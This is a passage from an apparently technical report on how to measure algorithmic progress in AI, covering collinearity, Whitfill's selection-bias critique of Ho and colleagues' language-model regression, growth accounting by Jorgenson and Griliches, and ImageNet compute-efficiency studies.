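| Doublings per step from data | Doublings per step from architecture | Fit to the diagonal | Prediction for the 2019 architecture on 2023 data | Prediction for the 2023 architecture on 2019 data |
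|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | perfect | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | perfect | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | perfect | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | perfect | 6 | −2 |

The four explanations differ only in their predictions for the cells that nobody tried. Adding the calendar year to the regression makes the problem worse, because the year rises in step with both scores and becomes a third possible explanation for the same improvement. This is an extreme case of collinearity, in which explanatory variables move together so closely that the regression cannot separate their effects.

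Software will often still print a definite answer. If the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, as Ho and colleagues' does, the penalty can select one of the equally good fits. A penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients, for example, would split two doublings evenly between data and architecture, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². It would produce this even split whatever the true causes were.

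Real history is messier, with old datasets staying in use and some laboratories moving faster than others. The scores would then be highly correlated without being identical, and a regression could in principle separate them. The cost in precision follows from the variance inflation factor. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error grows by the square root of that:

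| Correlation r | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | infinite | no separate estimate |

Suppose each model has a data score and an algorithm score with the same spread, and each score has a true effect of 0.5 on the logarithm of effective compute. If the scores were uncorrelated and the standard error were 0.15, the 95% interval for the effect of data would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, enough to show that both data and algorithms mattered. At a correlation of 0.90, the interval would run from −0.17 to 1.17, and at 0.95, from −0.44 to 1.44. Since the two effects add up to 1.0, both wider intervals are compatible with data having contributed nothing or everything. To recover the original precision at a correlation of 0.95, researchers would need about ten times as many models, which means nearly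 2,400 instead of the roughly 231 usable models in Ho and colleagues' sample.

The regression estimates the combined effect of data and algorithms more precisely than either effect alone. In this example, at a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the sum is about 0.15, compared with 0.48 for each effect. When the fit overestimates one effect, it underestimates the other by nearly as much, so the errors mostly cancel. A regression can therefore give a fairly steady doubling time even when its split between data and algorithms varies widely.

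The correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 are only examples. Nobody has scored the data quality of the historical models, so the real correlation is unknown. With more than two explanatory variables, r² becomes the proportion of variation in the data score that all the other variables together can predict. Adding training compute and the date can raise that proportion but not lower it.

### Recipes that changed all at once

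Ho and colleagues warn in the preprint that algorithmic improvements and scaling happened at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Datasets also changed during this period. Around the time of the first GPT model, many developers moved from recurrent networks to transformers, from the benchmarks' own training text to much larger collections, and from whole words to smaller pieces of words. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which Ho compared, also differ in both network design and training text.

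In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the recipe stays the same within each LLaMA family, so each family's slope shows the effect of compute without the effect of a better recipe. Comparing families still doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because Meta could change the text and the training method together from one family to the next.

The historical record does include some new architectures trained on old datasets. In the published table of shares, larger datasets account for 0.0% of the improvement from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, so the two models had the same number of training tokens. Presumably both were trained on the standard WikiText training split. Academic researchers kept testing new architectures on such old datasets for years. The regression makes no use of these combinations because it leaves out which text each model was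 trained on.

### Runs that would break the tie

If the effects of data and architecture simply added up, two well-chosen extra cells in the simplified grid would be enough to separate them. Training the 2019 architecture on the 2021 and 2023 datasets would give the effect of each dataset, and subtracting those effects from the diagonal would leave the effects of the architectures. Training the newer architectures on the 2019 dataset would also work, since it would give the architecture effects and leave those of the datasets. The rebuilt 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which improved sharply on WikiText when researchers changed its training text, is one row of such a grid. Patel and Han's experiments fill in a grid of this kind for language models.

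If many developers trained models on the same public dataset over several years and published their compute and settings, researchers could compare models from different years without a change in the training text. Any improvement might still come from the optimiser, better-tuned settings or the architecture. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would also have to hold the optimiser and settings fixed.

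Researchers in other fields have run such swaps. In a 2020 "time leap challenge" that Ho and colleagues describe, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed about equally. A chart of each year's best solver on that year's best machine could not have shown their relative contributions.

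It is hard to imitate such an experiment by discarding models from the data behind the published estimates. Ho and colleagues refitted the preprint's equation without the transformers, which removes the largest change of architecture. The central estimate was 8.8 months, close to the original, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. With roughly half the sample gone, the estimate was too imprecise to show that there had been any progress.

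Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. For historical data, he instead proposes using an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their algorithms. An instrument for data quality would have to change the training text without changing the algorithms. A court order that made some developers drop a large collection of books might qualify, if they did not also change their training methods in response. Whitfill doesn't name an actual instrument, and a suitable one may be hard to find.

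Swaps can also be hard to interpret, because the effects of data and algorithms may not be additive. Suppose that new data and a new architecture each bring one doubling alone but four together. Two of the four doublings exist only in combination, perhaps because the old network was too limited to benefit from the new text. Data then get credit for one of the four doublings if they are changed first and three if they are changed last. Under the T/(1 − s) rule, an 8.4-month doubling time becomes 11.2 months in the first case and 33.6 in the second. A full grid would reveal this interaction, which is a good reason to train more than the minimum number of combinations. It would not establish which order is correct, so researchers would have to adopt a convention, such as averaging over both orders.

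### The economists' residual

Economists have a residual of the same kind. The method that Robert Solow put into its standard form in 1957 subtracts the growth of labour and capital, weighted by their shares in the total value of inputs, from the growth of an economy's output. Economists often called the remainder technical change. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, objected that relabelling it "Technical Progress" left the growth unexplained. They proposed that if economists measured inputs accurately, almost nothing would remain.

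In their starting figures for the US private economy between 1945 and 1965, output grew by 3.49% a year and inputs by 1.83%, so inputs explained 52.4% of output growth. Better methods of adding up different goods raised this share to 54.3%. New price indexes for buildings, equipment and inventories raised it to 61.0%, and adjusting for how intensively people and machines worked raised it to 71.6%. They then made further adjustments, including one for the quality of labour.

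Price indexes are the closest parallel to data quality. Statisticians measure the quantity of capital by dividing spending by a price index. If machines become both better and more expensive, and the index counts the whole price increase as inflation, the improvement is left out of the measured input and included in the residual instead. Jorgenson and Griliches give the example of new cars, whose official price index rose by 62% between 1947 and 1959, while an estimate corrected for quality rose by only 31%.

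*Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* (Griliches, 1988), a retrospective on this work, gives an even simpler example. One measure of fertiliser added up nitrogen, phosphoric acid and potash by weight, as if a pound of each were equally useful. Griliches compared the prices of different mixtures and found that weights of about 3.5, 2 and 1 were more accurate. A token count likewise treats all tokens as equally useful, but most text on the web has no price from which to estimate better weights.

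Wages gave economists similar evidence about labour. Differences in pay are some evidence of differences in the quality of work, and they come from outside the growth accounts. Griliches recalled that the adjustment for labour quality caused little controversy. But he and Jorgenson had also adjusted for the use of machines, relying on the electricity consumption of factory motors and applying the result to all capital, including houses. After criticism from the economist Denison, they gave up most of this second adjustment, and the share of productivity growth they could explain fell from 94% to 43%. If those shares applied to AI, the T/(1 − s) rule would turn an 8.4-month doubling time into almost 12 years at 94% and about 15 months at 43%.

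Griliches also warned that a smaller residual does not prove that an adjustment is correct. In many industries, capital grew faster in the 1970s without a comparable rise in output growth. Economists then attributed more of the growth to capital and the residual shrank, but they understood the period no better. Griliches preferred to estimate how inputs affected output and to check whether an adjusted input had the effect the adjustment implied. A data quality score needs the same kind of check, because it could shrink the date coefficient simply by rising every year. Researchers can test the score by changing the text, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same, and checking whether the score predicts the result.

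## Can unrecorded data quality make the doubling time itself wrong?

Unrecorded data quality can make the doubling time itself wrong because developers in the same year train on text of very different quality. If those with better text also tend to choose larger datasets, or smaller ones, the regression misestimates the effect of an extra token, which makes its estimate of total progress wrong too. If every developer's text had improved at the same pace, the doubling time would correctly measure progress in data and methods combined, and the only mistake would be to call all of it algorithmic.

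Whitfill argues against the assumption that all models published on the same date benefit equally from progress. He points out that, taken literally, this assumption would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than university researchers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some evidence against the assumption, since it estimates a separate effect for each developer and attributes part of the gains in benchmark performance to "company secret sauce".

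### A hidden term for each model

Whitfill keeps the exponential trend in the usefulness of a token but lets each model deviate from it:

q_D = exp(β′(Y − Y₀) + ε_D)

The deviation ε_D is positive when a developer gets more out of each token than is typical for that year. By definition it averages zero and has no trend over time. Whitfill describes it as algorithmic quality, but it covers anything that makes a token more useful, including filtering and deduplication. It can be large, judging by how much the rebuilt GPT-3 improved on WikiText.

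Random deviations would only add noise. But if developers learn from small experiments how good their training recipe is and then choose the dataset size accordingly, ε_D is correlated with D, which causes selection bias.

To work out the consequences, Whitfill assumes a model so large that the parameter term vanishes, and sets the irreducible loss to zero. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β ε_D

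The regression includes every term except the last. As before, progress per year is β_year/β.

Two more symbols make his result easier to read. Let k be the yearly growth of ln D. Let λ be the slope of ε_D on ln D once the time trend in ln D has been removed, so that λ measures how much better the larger datasets of a given period are. In a very large sample, Whitfill's formulas then reduce to

estimated β = β(1 + λ)

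estimated β_year = β_year − βλk

When λ is positive, larger datasets also contain better text, and the regression attributes both advantages to size, so its estimate of β is too high. Because datasets grow over the years, it also attributes too much of each year's improvement to that growth and too little to the date, so its estimate of β_year is too low. Both errors make progress look slower than it was. A negative λ reverses both errors and makes progress look faster than it was.

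By Whitfill's theorem, the bias in β_year/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε_D if datasets grew over time, β and β_year are positive, and λ is greater than −1.

### Curation can bias the estimate in either direction

Suppose one developer has ten trillion tokens and a large team to clean them, while another has one trillion tokens and barely filters them. If the first developer's tokens are 1.8 times as useful, that developer has 18 times as much effective data. The regression accounts for only the tenfold difference in size, so it overestimates how much a tenfold larger dataset improves a model. Whitfill considers this plausible because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering.

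Suppose that both developers start from the same crawl of ten trillion tokens, but one keeps everything and the other keeps only the best tenth. If the selected tokens are again 1.8 times as useful, the larger dataset contains only 5.6 times as much effective data. The regression therefore underestimates the value of size and overestimates progress over time. In Whitfill's example of a negative correlation, a company with much better methods might already have the leading product and see no reason to pay for more data.

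Evidence on how developers respond to better text is mixed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, cite work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. At a fixed compute budget, this would produce a negative correlation between data quality and dataset size. But in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best ratio stayed around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter whichever method the researchers used to select the text. Better text therefore need not mean a smaller dataset, unless filtering leaves too little text to train on.

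The WikiText test is another reason to expect a negative correlation in the sample used by Ho and colleagues. The benchmark's training split is small but closely resembles the test text, while web collections such as GPT-2's are much larger and resemble it less. If models trained on each often appeared in the same year, they would have lowered the estimate of β and made progress look too fast. Training the web-trained models further on the benchmark split would weaken this effect by an unknown amount.

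### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation using the actual dataset sizes and publication dates in the sample. He set β to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found for data efficiency. He then drew a random ε_D for each model, with a chosen correlation with ln D and none with the date, and fitted the regression without ε_D. He repeated this 1,000 times for each chosen correlation.

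| Correlation between hidden quality and ln D | Estimated progress per year | Implied doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 |
| 0 (true value) | 45% | 18.5 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 8.9 |

The doubling times are calculated by treating the percentages as continuous growth rates, as in the equation. At a correlation of −0.5, the regression gives a doubling time close to the well-known eight months when the true doubling time is a year and a half.

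Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on the distribution he chose for ε_D and especially on its variance. He set the standard deviation of ε_D to half of the average progress accumulated since the reference year, which is a guess.

We can judge that guess by working backwards from the estimates of 16.5% and 93%, which fit the formulas above if λ is about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other, with k at about 0.95. A λ of 0.25 means that a developer with ten times as much text has text about 1.8 times as useful per token, as in the first example of curation. Switching between two modern filtered datasets in the NanoChat contest made a difference of a factor of about 1.4. The simulation's results therefore don't require implausibly large differences in quality, but they do require quality to be related to dataset size across the whole sample.

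### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill also offers a rough estimate of the bias. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gives β_data as 0.040, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β_data, he suggests that progress may be overstated by around a factor of nine. With the preprint's β_year of 0.036, the growth rate of effective data would fall from 0.90 to about 0.10 a year, and its doubling time would rise from nine months to seven years. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

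The experiments come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens. They kept the method the same, which rules out the kind of selection that worries Whitfill. Their fit gave an exponent of 0.285. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart and obtained 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. They traced the difference to the original fitting procedure, which had stopped too early. Using 0.285 instead of 0.37 would make Whitfill's factor about seven. The factor would be about twelve if he kept 0.37 but replaced 0.040 with 0.030, the value in the final version of the paper by Ho and colleagues.

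Whitfill's own formulas give a reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. To reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, λ would have to be about −0.89. The same selection would have raised the estimate of β_year by 0.33k, but Whitfill's factor of nine corrects only the denominator, β, and not the numerator, β_year. The true β_year would be 0.036 − 0.33k, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. At the growth rate implied by the simulation, it is about −0.28, which would mean that tokens lost about half their usefulness every year. This is hard to believe and contradicts the theorem's assumption that progress is positive.

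The other difficulty is the irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues include it in their equation:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponent 0.3658 describes only how fast the data term shrinks. Because the constant 1.8172 doesn't shrink, doubling the data lowers the total loss by a much smaller proportion than the data term. A fit without a constant needs a smaller exponent to match this flatter curve, even if there is no selection.

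The size of the effect is given by the local slope, the percentage by which the total loss falls when D rises by 1%. It equals 0.3658 times the data term divided by the total loss. The figures below, for two models with 20 tokens per parameter, are calculated from the published coefficients. Neither Whitfill nor Besiroglu and colleagues report them.

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Total loss | Local slope for data |
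|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.44 | 0.088 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 0.014 |

The value 0.04 lies between these two slopes, so a regression that leaves out the constant could give a fitted slope of 0.04 even when controlled experiments give an exponent of 0.37.

The match is only approximate. In the equation used by Ho and colleagues, β_data applies only to the data term, which makes up roughly half of the predicted loss, so the slope of their total loss is nearer 0.02. The experimental equation gives a slope of 0.088 for the 100-million-parameter model, which is near the small end of the range that covers most of their sample, and about 0.027 at the top of that range. The two slopes therefore differ by up to about fourfold among the small models. Selection, the mixture of recurrent networks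 and transformers, and the difference in test text could each explain some of the gap.

Ho and colleagues noticed the low exponents and attributed them mainly to the range of compute in their sample. They compared their fit with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and with the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, who reported a compute exponent of only about 0.048. Between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, the curves have similar slopes despite their very different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues ran controlled experiments and used a formula with no constant for irreducible loss, so small exponents can evidently arise without selection by developers.

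### Does the missing constant change the doubling time?

The doubling time depends on the ratio β_year/β, so an error that shrinks both coefficients in the same proportion doesn't change it. Leaving out the irreducible loss has roughly this effect. For the 100-million-parameter model, the data term is 24% of the total loss, so any percentage fall in the data term produces a percentage fall in the total loss that is only 24% as large. This holds whether the data term falls because D rises or because a year of progress improves data efficiency. Both slopes are therefore 24% of their true exponents, and their ratio is unchanged.

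Restoring the constant should therefore raise β_year along with β. If β goes from 0.040 to 0.37, β_year goes from 0.036 to about 0.33. The rate of progress, β_year/β, stays at 0.90 a year, so the doubling time of effective data stays at about nine months. Dividing 0.036 by 0.37 would mix a coefficient estimated without the constant with one estimated with it.

The cancellation is exact only for models with similar losses. The data term falls from 24% of the loss in the smaller model to 4% in the larger one, and a single pair of coefficients averages over all such differences. Later models also tend to be larger, so the averages for dataset size and date may not shrink equally. The doubling time could change somewhat, but there is no reason to expect a ninefold change.

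Ho and colleagues refit the preprint's equation with a constant, which gave a doubling time of 8.8 months instead of 8.4. The exponents barely moved, so they put little weight on the missing constant as an explanation. But the constant was practically zero on WikiText-103, so the refit hardly tests what a substantial one would do. The value of 1.8172 can't simply replace it, because the rebuilt GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 5.59 on WikiText, a loss of 1.72, which is below that supposed minimum. The constant depends on the test text and on how a model splits words into tokens, and a smaller constant would weaken the dilution in the table.

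The comparison of exponents is poor evidence for a ninefold overstatement, but unrecorded data quality could still bias the doubling time by a factor of two or more in either direction.

### Ho's reply

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that his paper's assumption of equal software quality across laboratories is "clearly false", because some have better algorithms and data than others. He calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and repeats the possibility that the growth rate is nine times slower. Because the factor of nine applies to the exponent, his estimate of 3× a year would fall to about 1.13× a year.

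Ho nevertheless thinks efficiency improves several-fold each year. He points out that different methods give estimates of fast progress and that figures from computer vision are consistent with them. He also cites his comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. His best guess, including compute used in later stages of training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use observational data on overlapping sets of models. Ho says they share similar weaknesses. The comparison with GPT-3 is more helpful because it holds compute equal, so a misjudged slope distorts the result less. But if OpenAI's larger early models were trained on better text than its smaller ones, the trend in their scores overstates the effect of compute alone, which biases Ho's estimated gain of 2 to 5× a year downward. This makes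 a rate as slow as 1.13× a year look unlikely, at least on MMLU, though part of the gain may come from training text that resembles the test.

### What would remove the bias

Researchers could remove the link between data quality and size by taking several datasets, some carefully curated and some not, and drawing the number of training tokens for each run at random. Curated text would then be no more common in large runs than in small ones, so λ would be zero on average. Gundlach and colleagues apply the same principle to training methods by choosing the innovation and the compute themselves. Such experiments are affordable mostly at small scales, and a slope measured there may not hold for the largest models.

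For historical data, the alternative is the kind of instrument that Whitfill proposes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, uses an instrument to estimate how readily AI companies substitute computing power for researchers when wages rise relative to the cost of compute. More productive researchers might both earn higher wages and use more compute, which would bias the estimate. The paper therefore uses local wage levels to predict the wage a company has to pay, assuming that they affect its use of compute only through that wage. There are only 27 observations. The instrument is a strong predictor in one version of the analysis, with an F-statistic of 125, but in the other the F-statistic is 9.9, just below the usual threshold of ten.

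An instrument for dataset size would be harder to justify. A chip shortage, for example, would force some developers to train on fewer tokens, but they might respond by choosing the tokens more carefully. The shortage would then be an invalid instrument, because it would change data quality as well as quantity. Comparing models trained on exactly the same text avoids this problem because curation can't differ between developers, although differences in their methods can still bias the result.

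## What does ImageNet show about progress when the training set stays the same?

Image classification nearly provides the comparison missing from the language record, because researchers have trained and tested classifiers on the same image sets since 2012. These come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *FlashOptim* (2026), a paper on memory-saving optimisers, describes the usual version, ImageNet-1k, as having about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the proportion of test images for which a classifier's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the proportion for which the correct class is among its five best guesses.

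If two classifiers were trained only on the same ImageNet images and the newer one reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the compute, better training data can't explain the improvement. In the notation used for language models, q_data stays constant and all the growth comes from q_alg. Differences in how the data was curated also can't bias the comparison.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

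Hernandez and Brown used this control in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. For most designs, they trained open-source re-implementations from scratch and changed few of the suggested settings. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their own AlexNet reached. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.

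The compute for each design is proportional to the operations per image, multiplied by 1.28 million images and by the number of passes over them (epochs) needed to reach the target. The gains for VGG-11 and ResNet-50 below are calculated from the published compute figures:

| Design | Epochs to reach the target | Billions of operations per image | Compute efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
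| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, which gives the doubling time of 16 months.

EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the images, while the operations per image only halved, so fewer passes account for about four-fifths of its gain on a log scale. Hernandez and Brown call this improvement data efficiency, although the data were the same. This is direct evidence that a model can come to need far fewer training examples even when the examples don't improve, which is one reason not to attribute "data efficiency" in the language regression to better text.

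The figure of 44 is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the training compute for both AlexNet and EfficientNet is counted. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30× and lengthened the doubling time to roughly 18 months. The figure for EfficientNet's training compute came from correspondence with its developers, and it excludes the automated search they used to find the design.

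The schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) also had a large effect on measured efficiency. Many designs initially reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the rate by a factor of ten. Smoothing the schedule often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while hardly changing the final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown smoothed it for every design except AlexNet, for which they followed the original paper. A better schedule is a real improvement in training, but they chose this one because they were interested in early learning.

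"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" attributes the 44× drop in training compute to sparser networks, batch normalisation (rescaling signals inside the network during training), shortcut connections between layers, architecture search and more suitable model sizes, none of which involves new images. The pace was similar for a harder target. EfficientNet matched ResNet-50's accuracy with ten times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months.

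### A regression on 124 classifiers

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a faster rate from published results. They used 124 models tested on ImageNet-1k, with at most three from any paper. They excluded re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and models that involved architecture search, which should rule out EfficientNet.

Leaving out the error term, their equation is

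P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year(Y − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year(Y − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

P is top-1 accuracy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a log scale. Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so their logarithms are zero for AlexNet. When accuracy is high, the error is approximately the sum of a compute term and a data term, much as in the scaling law for language models.

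The published estimates are α₁ = 0.889, α_year = 0.159, α_compute = 0.154, β₁ = 1.783, β_year = 0.019 and β_data = 0.063. For AlexNet, they give an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual figure of about 63%. Extra compute can raise only the first factor, so the fit implies that no classifier trained on 1.28 million images with 2012 methods could have exceeded 86%, however much compute it used.

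The doubling time of effective compute is ln 2 × α_compute/α_year, or about 8.1 months with these coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the mean over refits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. That interval corresponds to effective compute growing by about 1.4× to 10× per year.

They call progress "compute-augmenting" if it acts like extra compute and "data-augmenting" if it acts like extra images. The second kind is barely detectable. Effective data grow by an estimated 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%. Using the same averaging over orders that Ho and colleagues later applied to language, Erdil and Besiroglu divide up the improvement between pairs of models:

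| Comparison | Compute-augmenting progress | Data-augmenting progress | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 64.7% | 5.9% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 35.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 24.2% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Across all the comparisons, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. In its summary, it describes over 75% of the algorithmic progress as compute-augmenting. The lowest share in the table is 80%, for the last pair.

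That share doesn't measure the contribution of better pictures, because developers might have made better use of the same pictures, and the equation can count that as either kind of progress. If a new design needs fewer passes over the images, as EfficientNet did, its training compute falls while the number of distinct images stays the same. The equation therefore counts the gain as compute-augmenting, although Hernandez and Brown call it data efficiency.

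### Which classifiers learned from extra images

More than half of the models in the sample trained on exactly the same ImageNet images. Of the well-known models, ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 trained on no more images than AlexNet, while BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e trained on many more. Erdil and Besiroglu don't name the extra collections, but Google's developers first trained these three models on versions of JFT, the company's private collection of at least hundreds of millions of labelled images. Other developers have used ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet-1k, with a similar mix of pictures.

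The regression measures all such collections by their number of images, so each extra image counts the same regardless of what it shows or how accurate its label is. With β_data at 0.063, a collection 100 times as large reduces the data term of the error by about a quarter, since 100^−0.063 is 0.75.

Developers usually train on the large collection first and then continue on ImageNet-1k, which is different from having a hundred times as many ImageNet pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding an exponent for how well learning transfers from one dataset to another, but it worked no better than the plain count. Because so many models share one training set, there is little variation from which to estimate the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu had to penalise large coefficients because about 5% of the refits otherwise gave unrealistic values for this effect.

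This weakens the control. The models known for extra images are recent, so the date coefficients would include some of the benefit of JFT pictures if those pictures helped more than their number implies, and the estimate of progress would be too low if they helped less. AlexNet and ResNet50 learned from the same pictures, which makes the jump between them a clean comparison, but its shares still depend on coefficients fitted to the whole sample. A refit on models trained only on ImageNet-1k would be more informative here than the headline estimate, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't report one.

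### Other ways for data to change

Developers can change what a network learns from a training set without changing the image files. *FlashOptim* describes a standard training procedure that resizes each image at random, cuts out a random square and sometimes flips it left to right. The network receives a slightly different version of each image in each epoch, but the regression still counts 1.28 million images. If later developers used more elaborate alterations, the regression would count the resulting gain as algorithmic progress.

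That label seems reasonable, because nobody collected new information. But it complicates comparisons with language, where the nearest equivalent might be to have a model rewrite each document in several ways. Researchers would probably call the result synthetic data. The rewriting model could also add knowledge from its own training text, whereas flipping a photograph of a dog adds only the assumption that the mirror image still shows a dog.

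Labels are a more serious source of outside information. A developer can keep the pictures and replace or supplement their human labels with another trained network's predictions, which is a form of distillation. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 vision transformer with an accuracy of around 87% as an example of what is possible without additional training data. Its developers used a machine annotator to label individual patches of each picture. The transformer's compute total doesn't include the annotator's compute, and if the annotator had learned from other pictures, information from those pictures would reach the transformer too.

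Researchers can also tune their designs to the test. They have compared models on the same 50,000 validation images for over a decade, and a lead of 0.1 percentage points is only 50 images. Some changes that raise the score may not help with other pictures. Conversely, training a network to resist deliberately misleading images can lower its accuracy on ImageNet but make it better at other classification tasks after further training. Gains from tuning to the test would still be non-data progress by this report's definition, but they would overstate how fast general methods improve.

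None of these leaks affects the 44× figure much. Most of the designs ran on similar code with similar settings, and the target was far below the best scores, where tuning to the test matters most. The regression is more vulnerable to them because it uses each developer's best published result, including the effects of whatever processing and labels produced it.

### Nine months or sixteen?

Both estimates concern ImageNet, yet one doubling time is almost twice the other. Erdil and Besiroglu blame the difference partly on the choice of target. Early models can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, which makes later methods look less valuable, whereas they might need an almost unlimited amount for a hard one. To illustrate this, they calculated how fast the required compute fell at different levels of top-1 accuracy:

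| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Their warning that the choice of target can change the estimate by around a factor of ten depends almost entirely on the last row, since the other four values differ by less than a factor of 1.5. Solving the equation for the required compute, using the published coefficients, 1.28 million images and methods from 2017, gives the first four halving times to within a tenth of a month of those in the table. The table therefore appears to be based on a training set of fixed size. With that many images, the highest accuracy the equation allows is about 86.7% in 2017 and 87.8% in 2022. No amount of compute would have reached the 88% target, so a halving time for it has little meaning.

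The same table contradicts their explanation. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, and at that level their equation gives a halving time of seven to eight months, not 16. If the equation is right, the easy target can't account for the gap.

They also suggest that re-implementations of old models benefit from faster software libraries, which hides some of the progress. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations in a given network. The regression's compute figures also come mainly from counts based on each model's architecture, dataset size and epochs. Faster libraries would matter only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from how long the chips ran.

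The gap may be due to chance, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Selection bias could also explain it, because the regression estimates the value of compute from budgets that developers chose. Hernandez and Brown avoided that problem by running most of the models themselves, though they covered far fewer designs and tuned them little. Their measurement is the more trustworthy of the two for the narrow question of how much compute it takes to match a given accuracy with the same images.

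Erdil and Besiroglu describe a smaller experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits and added modern techniques. Its error rate fell by more than half without extra data or compute.

### Recent work on ImageNet

Research from 2025 and 2026 adds measurements of particular techniques but no new yearly rate for image classification. The strictest control is in AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms that fixes the dataset, network, target and hardware. Entrants can change the optimiser, the batch size and how they select training examples. The nine tasks include training two ImageNet classifiers to an error rate of about 22.6% and a language model to a set perplexity on FineWeb-Edu text (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*).

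An optimiser called Schedule-Free AdamW came first among 13 entries. The second-placed entry was in effect a well-tuned version of AdamW, an optimiser from the previous decade. This is modest evidence that optimisers, as distinct from architectures, have improved slowly. But each entry had to use one configuration for all nine tasks, which penalised newer methods that need careful adjustment.

The ranking also depended on the target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, a newer optimiser called Muon rose from sixth place to first. So a researcher measuring progress in optimisers could reach a different conclusion about Muon by choosing a slightly easier target, even with the data and the network fixed.

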